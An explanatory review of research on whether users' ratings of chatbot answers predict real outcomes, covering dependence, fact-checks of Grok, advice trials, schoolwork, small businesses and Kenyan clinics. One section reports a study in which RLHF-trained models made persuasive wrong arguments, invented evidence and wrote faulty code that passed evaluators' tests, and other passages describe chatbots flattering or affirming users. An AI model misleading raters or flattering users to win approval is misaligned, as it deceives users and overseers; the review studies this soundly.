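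The study counts the first reply as disempowering, but that reply seems to do little harm. Both replies give the same core advice, and a hungry person who can't think straight may not benefit from another question. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

The near-neutral result is also milder than the thumbs data would suggest. Anthropic trained this preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers rather than to predict thumbs-ups, and that difference may have removed some of the users' apparent preference for being told what to do. Even if users reward disempowering conversations, the preference model used to train the chatbot won't necessarily reward them as strongly.

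Asking users again after they have seen the consequences could show whether they really want to defer to AI. Those who do should mostly still approve, including some whose decisions turned out badly. Evidence from the regretful Claude users can't answer this question, because the researchers selected them for their regret.

### Rating the same chat twice

Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight participants rate 71 chats on five-point scales, immediately and again about two days later. The participants' opinions mostly got worse. They did not rate the other 111 captured chats a second time.

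| Scale | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

A higher harmfulness rating is worse, so all five scales moved in the unfavourable direction the second time. The p-value is the chance of seeing a shift at least this large if ratings had no real tendency to rise or fall. By the usual threshold of .05, only the drop in trust is statistically significant.

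The clarity figures look odd because 29 ratings fell, by an average of almost two points each, and none rose, yet the p-value of .068 misses the threshold. If the 29 ratings were independent, it would be far below .001. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, in its common approximate form, gives .068 when just four values all move the same way. The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratings before running the test, and only about four participants changed their minds about clarity. Averaging is reasonable because one person's ratings tend to move together, but it shows how little evidence there is. The trust result isn't very secure either, because testing five unrelated scales gives a more than one in five chance of getting at least one p-value below .05 by luck.

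Ratings might also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with how the answer turned out:

- If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, there was more room to fall than to rise.
- The second questionnaire asked participants whether they would rate the chat differently after taking action, which rather invites them to change something.
- One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed them, and less inclined to take its feedback at face value.

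A comparison group that rated its chats again after two days, whether or not anything had happened, would have helped to separate these effects from hindsight. It would be particularly useful here because some second ratings may have had little to do with any event. The median gap between ratings was 47.9 hours, which is surprisingly close to two days for a prompt that depends on when a matching email arrives.

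The interviews provide better evidence that events changed people's minds. One participant ran code the chatbot had written, and another tried out ideas from a brainstorming session. A third followed a recipe, needed YouTube to understand the confusing parts, and ended up with less food than expected. The recipe wasn't among the rated chats, so it illustrates how opinions change but doesn't explain any number in the table. A fourth used a travel itinerary to choose attractions and hotels but changed the schedule because they had found the chatbot less dependable on things like hotel prices.

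Checking an answer could also improve someone's opinion of it. After discussing a school project with a chatbot, one participant read several papers on the subject and then raised the answer's ratings for relevance and accuracy. Other participants reconsidered an answer because of a Slack message or something they happened to read.

Delayed ratings matter for training a preference model mainly when some answers' ratings fall further than others', because this can reverse which answer people prefer. If every answer lost half a point after two days, every comparison the model learns from would come out the same way. Relevance ratings moved in both directions, which suggests that some preferences reversed, but the averages aren't enough to work out how many.

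The study also provides little evidence about the wish to defer, because 69% of the captured chats were about homework and relationship advice was one of the rarer categories. The first questionnaire asked how useful the answer was, which is probably the closest question to a thumbs-up, but the published comparison omits that rating and covers only the other five scales.

### Whether people keep asking

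Asking people to rate every answer twice is laborious. Measuring whether they keep using the chatbot is much easier, because the company already has the records. Continued use also reflects some things that ratings miss.

Chen and colleagues found that on compar:IA, slow answers did no worse in the vote but put some visitors off asking a follow-up question. Difficult questions get long answers, and long answers take longer to write, so a simple comparison of fast and slow answers would confuse the effect of speed with that of content. The researchers instead compared answers of similar length from the same model, whose speed varied with how busy the company supplying it was. Visitors had no control over that, so the delays were somewhat like random assignment.

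The published figures imply that roughly 22% of visitors asked a second question, so the loss of 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait was small. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. For votes, the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points per doubling. They found a similar drop in continued use across 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. Users were less likely to continue when congestion had slowed the reply, even in comparisons between models in use during the same hour.

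Votes would fail Prentice's condition as a surrogate for continued use, because the length of the wait helps predict follow-up questions even among people who voted the same way.

Waiting longer for an answer doesn't make it more complete, so fewer follow-ups after a delay probably mean that people lost patience. But when the answers differ, more follow-ups aren't necessarily better.

The same difficulty is worse for retention, which measures whether users still come back after days or weeks. Suppose half the people who ask for help with a quarrel return the following week if the quarrel is still going on, but only one in six return if it is over. A chatbot that settles 60 quarrels out of 100 gets 30 return visits, 10 from people whose quarrel is over and 20 from the rest. A chatbot that settles only 30 gets 40 return visits. A company that judged the two by retention would choose the one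 that settles half as many quarrels.

Retention is still useful evidence for some kinds of work. A programmer has new code to write every day and will probably stop using a chatbot whose code doesn't run, so a return visit is reasonable evidence that the last one helped. Retention is least informative where success removes the reason to come back, as it does with many personal problems.

In some of the Claude conversations, people kept returning without much sign of benefit. One group of users came back for instructions on each new message to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, without appearing to get better at writing their own. Another group compulsively consulted Claude about medical, legal and family matters, and about whether to shower or eat first, and kept doing so after saying they meant to act independently. The classifier for distorted actions also covers regret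 about returning, and its instructions give "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't" as an example.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to test whether people are drawn to disempowering help by looking at the popularity of different subjects. For each month of the rated conversations, they compared a subject's share of the total with the rate of disempowerment potential within it. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users prefer conversations with disempowerment potential, because there were only 14 months of data and disempowerment potential was rising overall. With that overall rise, a subject whose share is growing will tend to show a positive correlation, and one whose share is shrinking, as software's was, a negative one. The researchers point out that such correlations could appear even if users disliked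 disempowerment in every subject, as long as they disliked it more in some than in others.

Severe dependence on the chatbot is rare, at about 1 in 2,500 conversations by Anthropic's count, so it can't explain much of why people ordinarily come back. It can affect measures of total use more, because some of these conversations are extremely long. One person who exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot adds as much to the total as 100 people who exchange three each.

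## Ratings of factual answers and later correction

Researchers can check factual answers without the user's help, so they should be able to count how many user-approved answers later proved false. So far no study has done this at scale with real users' ratings. The closest studies include either real users' votes or later corrections, but not both.

### Extracting, dating and checking a claim

To link a user's rating of an answer to any later correction, someone has to extract the factual claims from the answer, record the date of each claim, and check it against a later source.

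Extracting individual claims matters because a thumbs-up covers a whole answer, which may contain many claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 1,448 chatbot conversations yielded 12,681 claims, each with a truth score out of 100. Only 4.3% of the claims scored 50 or less, but about a quarter of the conversations contained at least one. The amount of falsehood that users seem to approve therefore depends on the cutoff score and on whether one counts claims or conversations. More than half of the low-scoring claims scored exactly 50, and counting those as accurate would lower the error rate among claims to 2.1%.

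The date matters because some claims are false from the start and others become outdated. Suppose a chatbot says on 3 March that a museum opens on Mondays, the user clicks thumbs-up, and a check on 10 June finds that it doesn't. If the museum never opened on Mondays, the user approved a false claim. If it changed its hours in May, the user was right to approve the answer. A claim can also be outdated, and therefore false, when the chatbot makes it, as ChatGPT's description of the repealed workplace policy apparently was.

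The checker therefore needs to know what was true on the day of the answer as well as what is true now. The museum's website will probably show only the current hours.

### What voters overlook

For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots that could search the web, then voted for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 24,069 of these conversations and 12,652 votes in *Search Arena*.

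In about 800 of the conversations, the researchers checked whether the citations supported the claims. A language model split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the webpage it cited, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then estimated how the number of each kind of pair affected an answer's score, using the same kind of formula as preference models. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting pairs and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In either case, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would give an answer about a 57% chance of winning if everything else were equal. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect.

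Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of citations without checking them, but this doesn't show that they preferred false answers, because a claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant. Longer answers also tended to win, and they have room for more citations of every kind, so a preference for length may explain part of the result. Some of the cited pages may also have changed before the researchers fetched them for their analysis.

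Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the votes as a measure of correctness, though users sometimes noticed outdated information. In one example, the winning answer to a question about sports news cited a news outlet's sports pages and was more up to date than the losing answer, which cited Wikipedia.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a direct but very small fact-check. In 50 conversations where users had chosen between answers, 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. However, an expert on Italian comics tested the model repeatedly and caught it making things up. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda, so disapproval isn't a reliable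 sign of error either.

In a larger experiment, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones by reading them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, randomly assigned 5,151 American adults to see a correct or an incorrect chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the incorrect ones 3.63.

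The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right. Among participants whose example included some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. These ratings before and after a correction are a limited form of linked record, because the participants hadn't asked the question themselves and saw the correction on the next screen. Few users get a correction that quickly, or at all.

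### Evaluators and persuasive wrong answers

Training a model on the approval of raters who can't spot its errors might make those errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. The researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts with existing answer keys and software tests.

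| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, preference model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preference model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests standing in for human judges | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, if at all, but evaluators approved their answers more often. When answering questions about the passages, they made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests.

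The study became a standard reference for the idea that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but its training setup had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models weren't given the passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

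Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, using full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't affect the finding that people approved more of the original model's wrong answers. That finding is decent evidence that people in a hurry miss persuasive errors, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces them.

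In all the studies described so far, the correct answer was available when people gave their ratings. The answer key for a passage already existed, and a pharmacist could have corrected the drug dose. These studies therefore measure only what raters missed with the time and knowledge they had. Measuring what nobody could have known yet requires a source that appears after the rating.

### Corrections that came later

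On X, users often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. Grok usually answers within about a minute. Volunteers can also write corrections called Community Notes, which X displays under a post if other volunteers find them helpful enough. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) matched questions that users put to Grok in January and February 2026 with the notes X had released by October.

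Grok judged 9,785 of the posts true, and 152 of these (1.6%) had a displayed note calling the post misleading. Notes usually came later than Grok's answers. Across all the posts with a displayed note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

A language model sorted the 171 notes displayed on the 152 posts by type of objection. It classified 98 as objections that the post's central claim was false, and only 10 as objections that the claim had been accurate but was now out of date. Most of the others were about framing or missing context. Outdated claims would probably make up a larger share over a longer period, since few facts go out of date within a day.

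These are dated AI answers with later corrections, but the researchers didn't observe whether users accepted what Grok told them. The notes also correct the post, not Grok's reply, and where a note and a reply conflict, the note could be wrong.

The absence of a note is even less informative. Wack and Warren used a second AI model, from Perplexity, to check a sample of posts. It reached a verdict on 177 posts that Grok had rated true, and rated 28 of them (16%) inaccurate. At most 1% of the posts Grok had rated true had a displayed note that labeled the central claim false. Even if the second model was wrong about half of those 28, most of Grok's errors had no displayed note correcting them.

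Forecasts offer a cleaner test because raters can't look up the answer yet. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's written reasoning without seeing the probability attached to it. The researchers compared 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations with the forecasts' eventual accuracy.

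The correlation between ratings and accuracy was 0.07, so ratings accounted for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. Raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they barely penalised extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast. Luck explains only part of the weak correlation. A sensible forecast of 80% will look bad whenever the event doesn't happen, but a score built from a language model's reading of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.23.

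Forecasters' average ratings were much more closely correlated with accuracy than single ratings were, with a correlation of 0.40 among the 141 forecasters who had at least ten rated explanations each. A chatbot's average rating might likewise be more informative than any single thumbs-up. But people wrote these explanations, and unlike many chatbots, they had not been trained on thousands of earlier ratings to write what raters like.

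### Matching a correction to a rating

That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* describes a case that shows what a full link would involve. Grok told users that some footage used by the broadcaster MSNBC was from 2017, when it was really from October 2025. Two days later Grok was giving the right year. If one of those users had clicked thumbs-up, the linked record would look like this:

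| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The footage is from 2017 |
| Rating | Thumbs-up, day 0 (imagined) |
| Later finding | The footage is from October 2025 |
| Date of finding | Day 2 |
| Kind of error | False when made |

The kind of error is easy to identify because the date of a recording doesn't change. Matching the answer to a later correction is harder, because the correction would say that the footage is from 2025 without mentioning the conversation in which Grok said otherwise. A computer would have to recognise that both statements are about the same video. An identifier for the post containing the video would help, but most chatbot conversations have nothing comparable.

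Checking too early could also have confirmed the mistake. Grok's answer was based on a Community Note that someone had proposed but other volunteers had not approved. An automatic checker that relied on the same note on day 0 would have marked the claim as true.

The thumbs-up would probably stay in the company's records, since Grok's later answers went to people who asked later. To change the rating, the first user would have to hear about the correction, remember the conversation and go back to it. Most users don't rate answers even once. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns in a chatbot for software developers. People did revise their opinions in the browser-extension study, but the software prompted them to.

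These rates leave very few usable records. Suppose a chatbot calls a million posts true, users rate 0.6% of those answers, and 1.6% of the posts later display a note. If ratings and notes are unrelated, about 96 cases will have both, and perhaps 55 of those notes will say that the central claim is false.

Those 55 wouldn't be typical either. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on 6.2% of the most-liked fifth of posts and 0.1% of the least-liked fifth. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that attract notes. Professional fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false, and only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true". X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so a company relying on these notes would see only answers proved wrong.

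Selection of this kind can distort the results in either direction. In a made-up example, users approve 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are false. Fact-checkers examine 20 of the false answers and 5 of the true ones. Counting only the checked answers gives an error rate of 80%, while assuming that every unchecked answer is correct gives 2%.

A company could avoid this by checking a random sample of rated answers, once against sources from the day of the answer and again a year later. Outside researchers could try the same with the Search Arena votes, which are public and date from March to May 2025. Miroyan and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the votes with measures of factual accuracy.

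## Trials that checked how AI advice turned out

Researchers can't look up whether someone should have confronted their sister, as they could a museum's opening hours. To find out how advice turned out, they have to ask people later or measure something that good advice ought to improve, such as an exam mark, a shop's profits or a patient's health. Several randomised trials have done one or the other. Most also collected participants' opinions of the AI, but they rarely matched each person's opinion to what happened to that person later.

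### What people did after one conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their own situation. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o.

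In eight of the groups, people discussed the subject they had chosen. These groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, asked for specific actions, and included the person's details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, of about 250 people, talked about a hobby or interest. Right after the conversation, participants rated it and said whether they intended to follow the advice. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed it.

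Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. These figures don't necessarily show much influence, because following advice could mean trying a new crochet stitch, taking a ten-minute walk or phoning a friend. They are also self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues point out that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that made them look good.

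People with the most serious problems followed the advice less often, but 62% of them still did. People with moderately serious problems followed it most often. The researchers also had a language model judge how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggested action was, and found no clear difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice. They worry that users don't become more careful when more depends on the answer.

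That worry is reasonable, but most of the conversations were about fairly low-stakes matters. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore can't show how readily people would have followed bad advice.

The trial has linked records of whether people followed the advice, because the researchers matched each person's answers on the first day to their report weeks later. People who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, as were people who found it surprising. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was had no detectable effect of their own. These ratings could still matter, because the same statistical model included intention. Someone who thinks advice is valuable probably intends to follow it, so intention may have absorbed the effect of the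 other ratings.

A button labelled "I'm going to do this" might therefore predict behaviour better than a thumbs-up, but it wouldn't necessarily identify good advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them or sought their approval. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and they note that people who seek compliments may also be more inclined to follow the chatbot's advice.

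### Whether it made them feel better

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety and sleep into one wellbeing score. Talking about a hobby temporarily raised people's wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to a statistically undetectable 0.02, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Mood gains also fade in other experiments with chatbots.

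Within the advice groups, people who followed the advice had gained 0.11 points more by the follow-up than people who didn't. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, and hobby tips probably don't do more for wellbeing than help with a personal problem. People who feel ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later. Some people may also tend to give positive answers to both questions.

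The study's title ends with the claim that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the comparison shows only that discussing a problem did no more good than discussing a hobby. It could also easily have missed a small benefit. The share of people who followed advice was 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups than in the hobby group, so if following advice raised wellbeing by 0.11 points, the advice groups' average would rise by only about 0.02. That is within the researchers' estimated range for the difference between the groups, −0.07 to 0.04.

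Of the three instructions the researchers varied, only personalisation made a reliable difference. When the chatbot had the person's details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. The researchers assigned personalised chatbots at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between followers and non-followers. But people with a personalised chatbot were no better off at the follow-up than people who had talked about a hobby.

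### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalisation over a longer period. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing an assigned relationship topic, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a description of each person based on a survey they had filled in before the study.

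The names of three of the study's measures are easy to misread:

| Name | What the researchers measured | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice uptake | How far people agreed, each day, that they would act on that day's advice | Lower on the first day with either kind, by 0.34 to 0.39 points out of seven |
| Over-reliance | How many impossible uses for a paperclip people accepted from an AI assistant | No clear difference |
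| Regret | Whether people regretted sharing information about themselves with the chatbot | No clear difference |

"Uptake" here means participants' willingness to act on the advice, since nobody checked whether they did. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its memory can't explain that day's gap. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise may have caused it. Willingness rose in all three groups over the five days, fastest in the survey group, which made up about half of its initial deficit.

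The chatbot in the survey group had much the same kind of information as the personalised chatbots in the UK trial, yet personalisation made people less willing to act on advice that day in one trial and more likely to say weeks later that they had followed it in the other. These results don't contradict each other, because the chatbots, topics and participants differed. They show why intention is a risky surrogate for behaviour. In the UK trial, people with stronger intentions were more likely to follow through, but a change to the chatbot that weakens intentions won't necessarily make people less likely to follow its advice.

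The over-reliance test used a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could ask an assistant for suggestions, some of which were physically impossible. The researchers offered ten cents for each valid use and another $2 if the whole list was valid, so participants had a reason to check. On average, members of the memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group. That result was exploratory, and it doesn't show over-reliance because those suggestions work.

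Participants rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They may have been learning how to get better help from it, or just getting used to it. The study ended on the fifth day, too soon to tell whether anyone's relationships had improved. The researchers had five days of ratings from each person, but in their main analyses they compared the three groups' averages and didn't test whether the people who liked the chatbot most at first did better or worse later.

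### Preferring the adviser

People can think highly of advice and still do what they would have done anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

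Participants who had talked to the AI rated their adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who had talked to a person. Each difference was large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations. However, the human advisers were a weak comparison, since they were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI. The AI also affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. With either kind of adviser, participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative.

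Planned donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that advice has no effect, because the figures are compatible with AI advice having cut donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1. People in the advice groups had stated a preliminary amount before the conversation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

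When they suggested an amount, the AI recommended £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90, which helps explain why the two kinds of advice had such similar effects. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the £97, it gave the full amount to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it seems to have adjusted its recommendation to suit the person.

In this experiment, Maier and colleagues compared group averages, and people made their decision minutes after getting the advice. The decision had no right answer, so the experiment tests whether advice changed it, not whether people decided well.

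### Following advice, regretting it and benefiting from it

Suppose a chatbot advises four employees to ask for a pay rise. The first asks, gets one and is delighted. The second is refused but is glad to have tried. The third gets a small rise, unaware that the company was about to give everyone a larger one. The fourth never asks. None of the three who followed the advice regrets it, but at most one of them is better off because of it.

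Whether people follow advice depends heavily on how easy it is to carry out, so a chatbot could raise its follow rate by suggesting only small, pleasant things. The best advice may be to have a difficult conversation or see a doctor, which many people will put off.

Regret is an opinion that depends on what the person finds out. The third employee has no regrets because, like the dishwasher buyer in *RLHS*, they don't know what they missed. People can also regret good advice that turned out badly by chance, or be grateful for bad advice that happened to do them no harm.

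Advice worked if the person ended up better off than they would have been without it. A randomised trial can estimate this, but only as an average over many people. A linked record can show that one user approved of some advice, followed it and later got a pay rise, but not whether they would have got the rise anyway.

A trial can connect approval to benefit by randomly assigning different kinds of help and checking whether the kind people prefer also leaves them better off. Three research groups have come fairly close to doing this, using results that don't depend on the user's memory.

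### Practice problems and exams

Schoolwork is useful for checking the results of AI help because it is eventually marked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI help with mathematics at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, who had four 90-minute sessions each. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

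The table uses the results reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, scaled so that the result for students who had no AI is 100.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | About 100 |

A teacher who saw only the practice results would recommend the hint-giving chatbot first, the ordinary chatbot second and working alone last. On the test, students who had worked alone did as well as those who had used the hint-giving chatbot and better than those who had used the ordinary one. Practice scores presumably give some indication of learning when students do the work themselves, but they indicate much less when a chatbot did part of it, so they also fail Prentice's condition.

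The students' own opinions gave little sign that the chatbot had harmed their learning. In Bastani and colleagues' surveys, students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and students who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the test than they had. These results compare group averages, so they don't show whether the students who liked the chatbot most were the ones it harmed.

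The test came soon after the practice, so students misjudged what they had learned before they had time to forget it. The trial doesn't show how they would have done months later, or whether they would have used the chatbot more wisely after seeing their marks.

Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton she was concerned that students would use such tools "as a crutch". The harm seems avoidable, since students who used the hint-giving version did no worse on the test than students without AI. A newer model would make fewer mistakes than one from 2023, but that alone might raise practice scores further without getting students to do more of the thinking.

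### Advice for small businesses

Profit is a harder test of advice than an exam because it depends on customers, suppliers, competitors and luck as well as the owner's decisions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. They compared a GPT-4 business mentor that people could message on WhatsApp with a standard business guide (ICTworks, 2024).

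In the version published in *Management Science*, the researchers could not rule out that the AI mentor had no effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from access to the mentor, while those whose businesses were doing poorly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect when small firms' revenue varies so much from month to month.

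According to Otis and colleagues' later analysis, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A chatbot might suggest a discount, longer opening hours and a new product in a single reply. Two shopkeepers could each adopt one of the three, truthfully report that they had followed the advice, and get opposite results. Both would count as successes for the chatbot under a follow rate like the UK trial's.

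The explanation for the split is less certain than the split itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues gave a different explanation, saying that the weaker businesses did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. The researchers could randomly assign access to the mentor, but not the questions people asked or the suggestions they picked, so any explanation of why the results differed relies on observed differences between the entrepreneurs.

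Like the school trial, this one compares the average results of groups. It measures how access to the mentor affected revenues and profits, but doesn't link an owner's opinion of a particular reply to what it earned or cost them. Owners would also struggle to judge this themselves, because someone whose profits fell by 8% in a bad season might well think the advice had prevented a bigger fall.

### Clinics in Kenya

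Researchers have measured more of the steps between approval and outcome at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, than in any of the other trials. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o checks the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark means there is advice to read, and a red alert interrupts the officer until they acknowledge it.

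*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits from early 2025. Penda had given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool, in effect at random. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's responses and gave 94.5% of those a thumbs-up. All 36 who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, though 21 others with access didn't answer. Doctors reviewed a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found that clinicians who had used it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

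Clinicians approved of the AI's responses and care improved, but the timing suggests that approval alone wasn't enough. In the first two weeks, clinicians gave a thumbs-up to about 87% of the responses they rated. Yet they left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. This was partly because the software was slow. Penda then fixed the software, coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% after the coaching began, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% in the month before.

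During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The researchers couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. In the group without access to the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which it had generated similar warnings that the clinician couldn't see.

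The reduction in errors is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that patients were healthier. The reviewing doctors saw only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. The doctors also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

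When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen by clinicians with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor illness get better whatever the clinician does, so it is hard for any tool to make a measurable difference.

One of the study's secondary findings suggests that what patients do next can be a misleading measure of care. Among patients given inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care elsewhere without a referral, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues think that patients who receive the drugs they hoped for feel well looked after. Clinicians may also prescribe unnecessary drugs mainly for mild illnesses that soon clear up. In either case, a clinic that judged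 care by how many patients stayed away from its competitors would reward inappropriate prescribing. The comparison links the quality of each visit to the same patient's later behaviour, but the researchers devised it after the study, and the medicines were not assigned at random.

The published results don't link the thumbs-ups to patients' recovery. Penda has the data to do this, since each rating and each patient outcome belongs to a particular visit, but the number of poor outcomes would be small. Clinicians gave 1,069 thumbs-downs. If 39% of those came from visits where the patient later answered the phone, and 3.8% of those patients were not feeling better, Penda would have about 16 poor outcomes after a thumbs-down to compare with those after a thumbs-up.

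### A larger test of patients' health

The main outcome of a second trial at Penda, which began days after the first study ended, was patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

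Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's.

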